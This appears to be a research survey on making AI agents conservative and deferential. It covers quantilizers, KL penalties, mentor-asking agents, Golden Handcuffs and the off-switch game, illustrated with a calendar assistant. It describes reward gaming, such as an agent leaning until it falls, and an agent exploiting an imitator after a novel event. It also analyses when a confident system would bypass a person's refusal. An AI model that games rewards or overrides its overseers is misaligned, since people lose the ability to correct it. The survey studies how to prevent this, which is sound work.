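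The calendar assistant could benefit in the same way. Perhaps every message the manager has approved says when she is free and gives no medical reason. A rule that permits "polite messages that offer another time" would allow the assistant to name the clinic. Adding "and say nothing else about her day" would prevent this, and the assistant could learn the stricter rule without considering privacy. But it would still offer her free afternoons, because she has approved many messages that do so.

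Conservative planning applies the same idea to how a system achieves its goal. A system asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building one with nanomachines, because people normally make burritos that way. If an unusual step is otherwise much better, the system can ask the user to check it. This recovers some of the usefulness lost by avoiding unusual methods, but the user may not understand the step or may approve it without looking closely.

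Yudkowsky also worries that even a narrow concept may contain a few dangerous instances, which a powerful system may find when it searches for the instance that does best by some other standard. He suggests that the system might treat an instance as unusual if only that instance has the special property the search is looking for. But this could be hard to define, because an event might be special just because the system planned it.

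Christiano (2016) questioned whether systems need a separate notion of conservatism, and suggested in a comment that the system consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be one. Yudkowsky replied that this might still produce something strange. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the system might go far beyond ordinary freshness. Or it might learn how people judge burritos and make an odd object that completely convinces them it is one. He allowed that Christiano's approach and conservatism might coincide if the system considered enough hypotheses.

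Three days later, in another comment, Christiano (2016) argued that a good enough judge would make explicit conservatism unnecessary. If a system can learn which objects are definitely burritos, it can earn its reward reliably by making only those. The judge could check a random 1% of the results, spending 50 times as much effort on each as the system spent making it, and still use only half as much effort in total as the system. Yudkowsky asked whether such a judge could recognise poisons that its builders didn't know about. Christiano thought there was probably some way for the judge to succeed, but called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

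If the calendar assistant faces two privacy questions every 25 days, randomly checking 1% of its messages would catch one about every three and a half years. Christiano's argument is stronger if the assistant already understands what the judge would say.

### Impact penalties

An impact penalty lowers a plan's score according to how much it would change the world, usually compared with doing nothing. Sending 50 clients a list of commitments changes what 50 people know, so it would lose more points than offering one client two slots. The assistant can apply the penalty without asking whether the manager cares about privacy, although critics object that "impact" depends on human values.

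An impact measure may miss changes that matter. If it counts altered appointments and messages sent, naming the clinic adds only one sentence, so the measured impact barely changes. It also penalises good changes along with bad ones, so a strict penalty would discourage the assistant from fixing a badly organised calendar. Arbital presents conservative planning as a second line of defence. If a loophole in the impact measure led a system to plan on turning all nearby matter into pink cars, a step such as taking stars apart would still look very unusual.

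### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard a system optimises, instead of identifying which plans are dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarised her proposal in 2015. The system starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a competent human assistant might do. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that part at random.

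Suppose a human assistant might write any of 1,000 equally likely replies to the client. One names the clinic, and it gets the highest score because it is the friendliest. A maximiser always sends it. With q at 10%, the quantilizer picks at random among the 100 highest-scoring replies, so it names the clinic 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the human assistant.

This tenfold increase is the largest possible. A quantilizer either drops an action or raises its probability by a factor of at most 1/q. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is the harm it does, which cannot be negative, then

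Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) ÷ q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the trusted distribution's expected harm. The bound holds even if nobody knows what c measures, so it covers disclosed illnesses, lost afternoons and harms that nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm this low.

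A smaller q makes the system more useful but weakens the protection. If naming the clinic does 500 units of harm, the human assistant causes 0.5 units on average. The limit on the quantilizer's average harm is 5 units with q at 10%, 50 at 1%, and 500 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the quantilizer sends the single highest-scoring reply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

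The trusted distribution must also be safe. If human assistants routinely fill the manager's free afternoons, a quantilizer will too, and it may do so up to 1/q times as often. Repeated decisions can weaken the bound much more. Suppose a client can identify the manager's illness only from three revealing messages in a row, and a human assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing each one, so the chance of all three is 1 in a billion. A quantilizer that treats each message separately, with q at 10%, could raise this to 1 in a million, a thousandfold increase.

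Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that benefits the reward function doesn't count matter too. For example, a human assistant's replies may include small kindnesses, and selecting the highest-scoring replies may remove them. The guarantee therefore holds only for plain imitation unless there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests.

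Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated tasks. People demonstrated each task, but the reward was misleading. In the hopping task, for instance, the agent earned points for leaning forward, so the ordinary learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the ordinary learner in all three tasks, but one clearly did better than imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 1%. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including the pinball game, which was the only task to which the guarantee applied.

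Another difficulty, noted in *Embedded Agency*, is that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. MIRI's summary suggests, as a partial answer, that people rarely hand their work to a powerful maximiser, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would rarely do so either.

### Penalties for departing from human behaviour

Chatbot developers normally use a softer restriction. They subtract a penalty from the chatbot's reward for departing from a base model, which has learned to predict human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chatbot's probability of making a choice to the base model's, averaged over the chatbot's own choices. It is infinite if the chatbot ever makes a choice to which the base model gives zero probability.

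*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that this training would ideally produce. With a penalty weight of 1, that policy multiplies each reply's probability under the base model by exp(reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose again that 1,000 replies are equally likely and the one that names the clinic scores 10 points more than the rest. Its probability rises from 0.1% to 96%. With a penalty weight of 5, the policy uses exp(reward ÷ 5) instead, and the probability rises only to 0.7%. A quantilizer with q at 10% never gives that reply a probability above 1%, however large its reward. The KL penalty sets no such limit, so how well it protects against a mistaken reward depends on how large that reward is.

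A more basic problem is that the base model only predicts what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why this matters in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the manager's former secretary would never have named the clinic. The secretary's emails include no request that clashed with a medical appointment, so a model trained on them can't rule out a reply that names the clinic, and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always names the clinic has an infinite divergence from the secretary, but its divergence from the model is only the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit for divergences that use natural logarithms).

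Cohen and colleagues prove that a similar problem would affect even an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible computer program as a model of the human and gives shorter programs a higher prior. For any program that predicts the secretary well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the first request in Portuguese, and then predicts whatever would maximise the agent's reward. Before the event, both programs fit the records equally well. If the exception makes the second program 20 bits longer, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the first one's weight.

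The agent can therefore wait for the new event and then maximise its reward. In this example, the switch adds at most about 14 nats of divergence over the rest of the agent's life, even though no secretary would ever behave this way. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The maximum divergence that developers could safely allow grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

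No computer can run this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real one. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, using the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats in each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

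With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored the replies gave silence a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the silence had begun, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to its continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but less consistently. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations.

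GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the allowance per token was smaller. This suggests that developers should limit the total divergence over a conversation and not only the average per token.

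The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. The theorem also needs the most rewarding behaviour to be usually simple, which the experiment doesn't show. The behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is also far from catastrophic.

Other measures of the departure can be worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others. If the limit is 1%, the agent can move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if no human would ever take it. A KL limit would rule that action out, provided the agent could compare itself with real people instead of a model of them.

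A strict enough KL limit would prevent the silence, but also many improvements on what people already do. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and aim for only moderately superhuman performance. They propose a more pessimistic imitator that asks a person for help when its plausible models of human behaviour make different predictions, but they had no practical way to build one for a language model.

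## What can be proved about agents that ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent that asks for help must ask before it acts, because some mistakes are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example in which an agent has two possible actions. One earns a point every time, and the other moves the agent to a state where it can never earn anything. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result, since the only way to find out is to try one.

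Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid this difficulty. They prove that an agent's average regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, shrinks over time, but they either assume that there are no traps or divide time into episodes and don't count a trap entered in one episode against the agent in later ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms of the second type, if they work in general enough environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, a calendar assistant built this way would tell some clients about the manager's illness to find out whether she minds them knowing.

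The manager already knows which message is safe, so the assistant could ask her, but it would be no use to her if it asked about every message. The theoretical goal is therefore an agent that asks less and less often but stays nearly as safe as its mentor, the trusted person or policy that shows it what to do.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out an early version of this goal. Its learner receives questions one at a time and must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", in which case it observes the answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. There must also be a limit on how often the learner replies "I don't know", even if an adversary picks the questions.

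In one example, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 10 patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits what happened on previous evenings. If all the remaining pairs give the same prediction for tonight's group, it makes that prediction. If the predictions differ, it replies "I don't know" and watches what happens, which eliminates at least one pair. It can therefore reply "I don't know" at most 89 times, whereas a learner that memorised each group separately might need to do so 1,024 times.

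This works only if the list includes the true explanation. If the bar has two peacemakers, the learner may settle on a pair that includes one of them, then confidently predict a fight on an evening when the other is there. It discovers the problem only when it observes an evening that no remaining pair can explain.

Never guessing can also require many questions. Suppose the manager approves a message only if it meets every condition she cares about, and the assistant has to work out which of 20 possible conditions those are. A learner that holds a message back whenever it is unsure will make at most 21 mistakes, whereas one that must never be wrong could need on the order of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, questions. The 21 mistakes are all acceptable messages that the assistant held back, so they do little harm if a delay is harmless, but someone has to know that holding back is the harmless option.

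Li and colleagues designed their framework to make exploration efficient. In a navigation example, an agent that doesn't know what a road costs provisionally assumes it is free, which encourages the agent to try it. A cautious agent also needs to recognise what it doesn't know, but has to respond in the opposite way.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, so telling a client about the manager's illness could count. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

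This is a demanding standard. An assistant that writes 40 messages a day writes 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. If each message has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a year without one is 37%. Raising that to 99% requires reducing the risk per message to about one in a million.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If the manager would have a 99% chance of getting through the year and the assistant has a 95% chance, the regret is 4 percentage points. In ordinary learning theory, it is enough for the average regret per step to tend to zero, which allows any number of catastrophes as long as they become rarer. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the task gets longer. An agent with a longer task therefore has to be more careful from the start.

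The agent never observes its payoffs. This is realistic, because the assistant might learn that a message caused trouble, but it would never learn that a message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. To learn from the mentor's answers, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation, which means that what was safe in a similar case is probably safe here:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

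Here m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a there. L limits how fast the risk can grow with the distance between situations. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.05 apart, doing in one what the mentor would do in the other adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

### Why a good mentor and similar cases are not enough

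Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor on a share of steps that tends to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe if the task is long enough. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows every future situation in advance.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into many equal sections, and in each section a coin toss decides which action is completely safe. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section, and the risk falls to zero at the edges, so neighbouring sections can have different safe actions without violating local generalisation. The mentor's answer about one section gives the agent no information about any other.

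Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. The wrong action then carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per step. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of finishing without a catastrophe is at best about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to finish.

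No real manager changes her mind 10,000 times in a random pattern, so the result is weak evidence about how often such an agent would fail in an office. It does show that the proof of safety needs the further assumption that the mentor's judgement follows some pattern the agent can learn.

### What the agent must know about its mentor

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows in advance and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers matches some policy in the class. For example, the manager might tell clients why she is busy only if the reason is less personal than some cut-off. The class of all such cut-off rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule would have her share the more personal of two reasons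 and withhold the less personal one.

If the class has a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that situations aren't too concentrated in one part of the range. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the theorem holds even when an adversary chooses the situations. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make by choosing each situation in response to what the learner did before. Requiring it to be finite is stricter than requiring a finite VC dimension, and cut-off rules on a continuous scale don't meet this requirement.

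The algorithm gives each policy a weight. At random moments, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently. At most other times, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights. It then looks for a similar past case in which the mentor took the action that policy proposes. If it finds one, it takes that action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

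Suppose the manager's cut-off is 0.27 on a scale of how personal a reason is. The assistant knows she uses a cut-off but not where it is, and it treats cases within 0.1 of each other as similar.

| Why she is busy | How personal | Proposed action | Nearest past answer with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another meeting | 0.20 | Share | None | Asks, and she shares it |
| A late train | 0.15 | Share | 0.05 away | Shares it |
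| The oncology clinic | 0.90 | Share | 0.70 away | Asks, and she withholds it |
| A hospital scan | 0.85 | Withhold | 0.05 away | Withholds it |
| A meeting at her son's school | 0.29 | Share | 0.09 away | Shares it, although she would not have |

The last row is a mistake. If L is 0.1, local generalisation limits the added risk to 0.9 percentage points. If one of the assistant's later random questions is about a similar case, every policy with a cut-off that is too high for that case will lose weight. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the regret each one can add. The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by that limit to bound the total regret.

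The assistant asks about the clinic only because the clinic is at 0.90 on the scale. If the scale measured appointment length, the clinic might be at 0.21, close to the ordinary meeting, and the assistant would name the clinic without asking. Plaut and colleagues note that the agent doesn't need to know how situations are represented, as long as it can measure the distance to past cases. But the distances must still reflect what the manager minds. A system that has never taken privacy into account is unlikely to have such a measure, so this assumption requires some of the knowledge a partially aligned system lacks.

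The assumption is also hard to drop. If every departure from the mentor's action is certain to be catastrophic, the agent has to avoid mistakes altogether. Plaut and colleagues prove that it cannot do this while asking only a few questions, even when the VC dimension is finite and the situations are well spread out.

Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class. If the VC dimension is 10, each situation is described by a single number and the algorithm runs for a million steps, the paper's upper bound on the size of that approximation is about 10⁵⁶ policies.

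### Earning reward without resets

An assistant can avoid sending catastrophic messages by sending none at all, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires the agent to earn a high reward. In the paper's model, each action affects which situations come next, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

The proofs compare the reward the agent earns with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap on the first of a million steps and the mentor would have avoided it, the agent can end up nearly a million points behind. Some earlier definitions measured only how well an agent did from wherever it had ended up. By that standard, an agent in the trap does perfectly, because nothing it could do there would be better.

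Because the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The new proof applies this guarantee to payoff functions that represent the chances of moving to particular states. An agent with low regret under all of these must reach much the same states as the mentor, and so earn nearly the same reward. The algorithm that avoids catastrophe needs no changes to achieve this.

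This is useful for values that nobody has written down. Even if the reward included the manager's privacy, the assistant would do nearly as well as she would, without having seen the reward function. The guarantee still depends on a measure of similarity, which here must reflect how actions change the world, including what clients know.

The guarantee also becomes very weak when situations are complicated. With T steps and n numbers describing each situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks and the average reward it loses per step are each at most T to the power −1/(2n + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms.

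| Numbers describing a situation | Limit after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A client's email would probably take hundreds of numbers to describe. The proved limits are upper limits, so an agent might do much better in practice, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting it with a set of examples would help considerably. They call the current algorithm "not ready for practical usage", citing the weak limits and its need for perfect distances, a known class of policies and full information about each situation.

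### Doing better than the mentor

Matching the mentor may not be enough if she is safe but inefficient. Kosoy's agent can learn to do better than its mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning she never enters a trap and always has some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action. If there are no traps, even an advisor who acts at random meets this condition.

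The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At intervals, it picks one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor no chance of taking that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor choose instead. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable.

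In the example with two actions, the agent needs to delegate only once. A sane advisor never takes the action that leads to the trap, so the action she takes must be safe. The agent can rule out the hypothesis in which that action is the trap and act alone from then on.

In general, the limit on the number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent considers. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the limit on delegations is only ten times as high, and the limit on the average reward lost per step falls to a tenth. The limits also depend heavily on the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring an unspecified constant, the limit on lost reward is informative only for horizons of more than 10¹⁹ steps. The proof also requires a finite number of states, but Plaut and colleagues point out that a real agent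 probably never sees exactly the same state twice.

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that permanently reduces the reward the agent can earn, and assumes the agent already knows the reward function. Suppose that function counts only client satisfaction, and the manager names her illness to a client 2% of the time, when she is in a hurry. If clients respond well, the agent may learn that naming the illness is the best action and do so every time. It would then earn more reward than the manager by always doing what she did only as an occasional lapse. A quantilizer would at least limit how much more often than the manager it named the illness.

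### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every world a computer program could simulate. Their agent collects the most probable models of the world until together they account for a fraction β of its total belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.

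The agent also learns a model of its mentor. To decide whether to defer, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's result exceeds the agent's own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case result is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring tends to zero, but they do not prove how long this takes.

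Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose the assistant has never named the manager's illness to a client. One of its models matches the true world exactly, except that it predicts zero reward for ever after any such disclosure. Until a disclosure happens, this model makes the same predictions as a correct one, so no evidence can favour either. If β is high enough to keep this model on the list, any plan that immediately discloses the illness has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent will either find a better plan or defer. The result covers any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, even if the designers never thought of it.

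This ambiguity makes the agent careful. Cohen and colleagues later used the same kind of ambiguity to explain why an imitator can't rule out strange behaviour after a new event.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the gloomy one starts with a probability a million times smaller. To guarantee a 99% chance that the agent never causes the event first, β must be within one ten-billionth of 1. The agent would have to take seriously almost every possibility it could not rule out, and would presumably depend on its mentor for a very long time.

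### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) achieves similar caution more simply. The real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

The agent normally maximises its expected reward. If the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Suppose a plan earns 1 at every step unless it leads to permanent disaster, which has probability p and value −L. The plan's predicted value is 1 − (L + 1) × p. The mentor takes over once p reaches 0.2% if L is 999, or 2 in a million if L is 999,999.

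Mentors also take over at random, for longer periods but less and less often, so that the agent can discover strategies it would have been too cautious to try. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as the best of its mentors on almost every step. Over T steps, the number of exceptions grows slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 exceptions in a million steps, or 1%.

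The safety result is that a large enough L prevents the agent from causing an unprecedented event. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event from the record of what has happened. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed but unspecified constant, the agent's own plans never cause the event before a mentor does. Preventing a simple event takes a smaller L because the prior gives more weight to simple models, including those in which the event leads to disaster.

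Many events that matter to people are not simple in this sense. A program that recognised the disclosure of an illness in any wording would surely need more than 1,000 bits, so L would have to be a number with over 300 digits. A program that recognised the first use of the word "oncology" could be much shorter, since the eight letters take 64 bits and the code to search for them adds only a little more. But an L large enough to make the assistant hand over before using that word would also make it hand over before using "parking" for the first time. With that L, the assistant might still tell a client that she will be on Elm Street, where everyone knows the oncology clinic is, if it had mentioned Elm Street before.

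The guarantee also weakens once an event has happened several times. If L is 100 times the minimum, the agent's own plans cannot cause any of the first nine occurrences, but they may cause the tenth. A manager who had mentioned her illness to nine clients might not want the assistant to treat this as permission to tell the rest.

A larger L makes the agent more dependent on its mentors. Suppose L is a billion, the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, and the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe. The proof then allows for up to about 70 trillion steps on which the agent hands control to a mentor because the predicted value is low. The real number could be much smaller, but at 40 messages a day it would take nearly five billion years to reach the limit.

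### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees depend on different combinations of assumptions.

| Agent | The mentor must | The agent must already have | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, both versions | Be as safe as people want the agent to be | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a good measure of similarity | Possible in principle, but expensive |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | A finite list that includes the true world and the advisor's behaviour | Possible for short lists |
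| Cohen and Hutter | Never cause the event first | Classes of models that include the true world and the mentor's policy | Practical only for very simple classes |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the event first | A prior that includes the true world | Impossible to do exactly |

A safe mentor is hard to provide. The manager may answer dozens of questions a day, some of them while tired, and Kosoy's proof doesn't apply if the manager has any chance of entering a trap. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that a mentor takes over situations that other policies have created. The manager might never disclose her illness in a conversation she had handled from the start, but the assistant could hand her one in which the client has already guessed half of it.

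The proofs require the agent's list of possible worlds to include the true one. A list of every computable world probably does, but no computer can work through it. If the list is shortened to make it manageable and the true world is left out, the agent can become confident of something false and stop asking its mentor.

Experiments might show whether rough approximations keep enough of the protection. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, report theoretical and empirical results for agents that learn partly from a teacher's demonstrations and partly by exploring. They combine learners that reply "I don't know" with learners that may make a limited number of mistakes. KnowNo, which used conformal prediction on a real robot arm, guarantees only an average success rate, so it doesn't rule out a permanent mistake. Ebtekar and Cohen say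 experiments must still establish whether any value of L makes a Golden Handcuffs agent both safe and useful enough for real tasks. They are somewhat hopeful that existing machine-learning methods could be adapted, since others have already trained neural networks to be pessimistic in a different context.

Even a perfect implementation would not learn what the manager values. Her values affect these agents mainly through her behaviour as a mentor and, for Plaut and colleagues, through the measure of similarity. Everything else in the proofs concerns familiarity. Relying on familiarity has an advantage over decision rules that use only a list of reward hypotheses, because an unfamiliar action can prompt a question even if nobody has thought of the value at stake. But the agents also ask about harmless novelties, a drawback Ebtekar and Cohen accept, and may overlook familiar actions that have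 become harmful.

For example, before the manager fell ill, she let clients book her free afternoons whenever the assistant asked. She now needs those afternoons for rest. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes, so their agent would treat her old answers as valid. An agent that avoids only unprecedented events would find hundreds of precedents for another booking. The assistant would keep filling her afternoons unless a random check prompted it to ask her.

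## When uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer, and whether the reason lasts

Another afternoon booking looks familiar, so a rule about unfamiliar situations doesn't require the assistant to ask. But if the assistant wants to do what the manager wants and isn't sure what that is, it might still have a reason to ask, because her answer could help it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a small mathematical model of this reason. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain about her preferences. It has a plan that is worth U to her, and she knows U. The robot can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by telling her the plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

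If she is rational, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore gives her whichever is larger, U or 0, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Deferring can never be worse, because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative.

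For the calendar assistant, the manager's "no" can serve as the off switch. Suppose the assistant could explain a postponement by naming the clinic. It estimates a 90% chance she would be glad, which is worth 10 points, and a 10% chance she would mind, which is worth −20. Naming the clinic without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the assistant asks, she approves only if she would be glad, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The extra 2 points are the expected harm that her refusal would prevent.

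Asking helps only because her answer depends on what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 3.5, half as much as going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, from which the robot would learn nothing about its plan.

If the person is perfectly rational, the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch, however confident it is. At 99% confidence, naming the clinic is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9. At 100%, the two are worth the same, and any chance that she answers wrongly makes asking the worse option.

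### People who make mistakes

Suppose the manager gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the question. Asking is then worth 9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e, or 9 − 11e. This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. This limit falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident.

| Chance that she would be glad | Value of naming the clinic | Value of asking if she never errs | Asking is best while her error rate is below |
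|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the first row, the assistant's best alternative to asking is to leave the clinic out, which is worth 0. In the other rows, the limit is the error rate at which a refusal would no longer change the assistant's decision. Suppose the assistant is 99% confident and the manager errs 5% of the time. If she says no, she is about five times as likely to have made a mistake as to really mind. Naming the clinic would still be worth about 5 points on average, so by its own calculation the assistant should ignore her.

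Sometimes a system should ignore the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. Milli and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue against constant obedience.

People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a model in which errors become rarer as the plan's benefit or harm grows. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

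gain from deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of an override

More uncertainty gives the robot a stronger reason to defer, provided that the person's answers follow her interests. Responsiveness measures how closely they do, as the average rise in her chance of approving an action for each extra point of value it has for her. If her answers don't follow her interests, responsiveness is zero, and deferring leaves only the loss from overrides, which are answers that go against the robot's best guess.

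*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions about bell curves and the pattern of errors. The person can give only two answers, so any irrationality amounts to some chance of giving the wrong one. The robot's decision depends on five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how often the person answers correctly in each case.

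Separating the two kinds of error has the awkward consequence that an overcautious supervisor gives the assistant a stronger reason to bypass her than a careless one does. In the example with 90% confidence, suppose the manager never approves a bad message but refuses more than 22% of the good ones. Asking her is then worth less than the 7 the assistant gets by going ahead without her, so it should not ask. If she approves everything without reading it, asking is worth exactly 7, the same as going ahead.

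Designers can't fix this by making the system as uncertain as possible. If the assistant should be 99% confident but its designers keep its confidence at 90%, it will keep asking a manager who errs 5% of the time. At the correct 99%, asking her is worth 9.4 and going ahead is worth 9.7. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt reduced their usefulness more when they had more actions to choose from. The approach therefore needs good calibration, including about the rare cases in which calibration is hardest to test.

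### Learning from her choices

The original game starts with the robot's beliefs already in place. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot forms them. The person first sends a message containing her choices between pairs of options. The robot infers her utility function from those choices, then either implements a new option, keeps the existing one or lets her decide.

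Researchers have proved that if a human sometimes errs, deferring is never the best choice for a robot that has no uncertainty about the human's utility. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only the best-fitting utility function. It deferred in some cases when it used any of three methods that kept an approximate probability distribution over possible utility functions, and the results differed fairly little between those methods.

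This is a good argument against relying on an ordinary reward model, which is also a single best fit. However, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to someone who errs. The proofs also assume that the person and the robot share a prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications.

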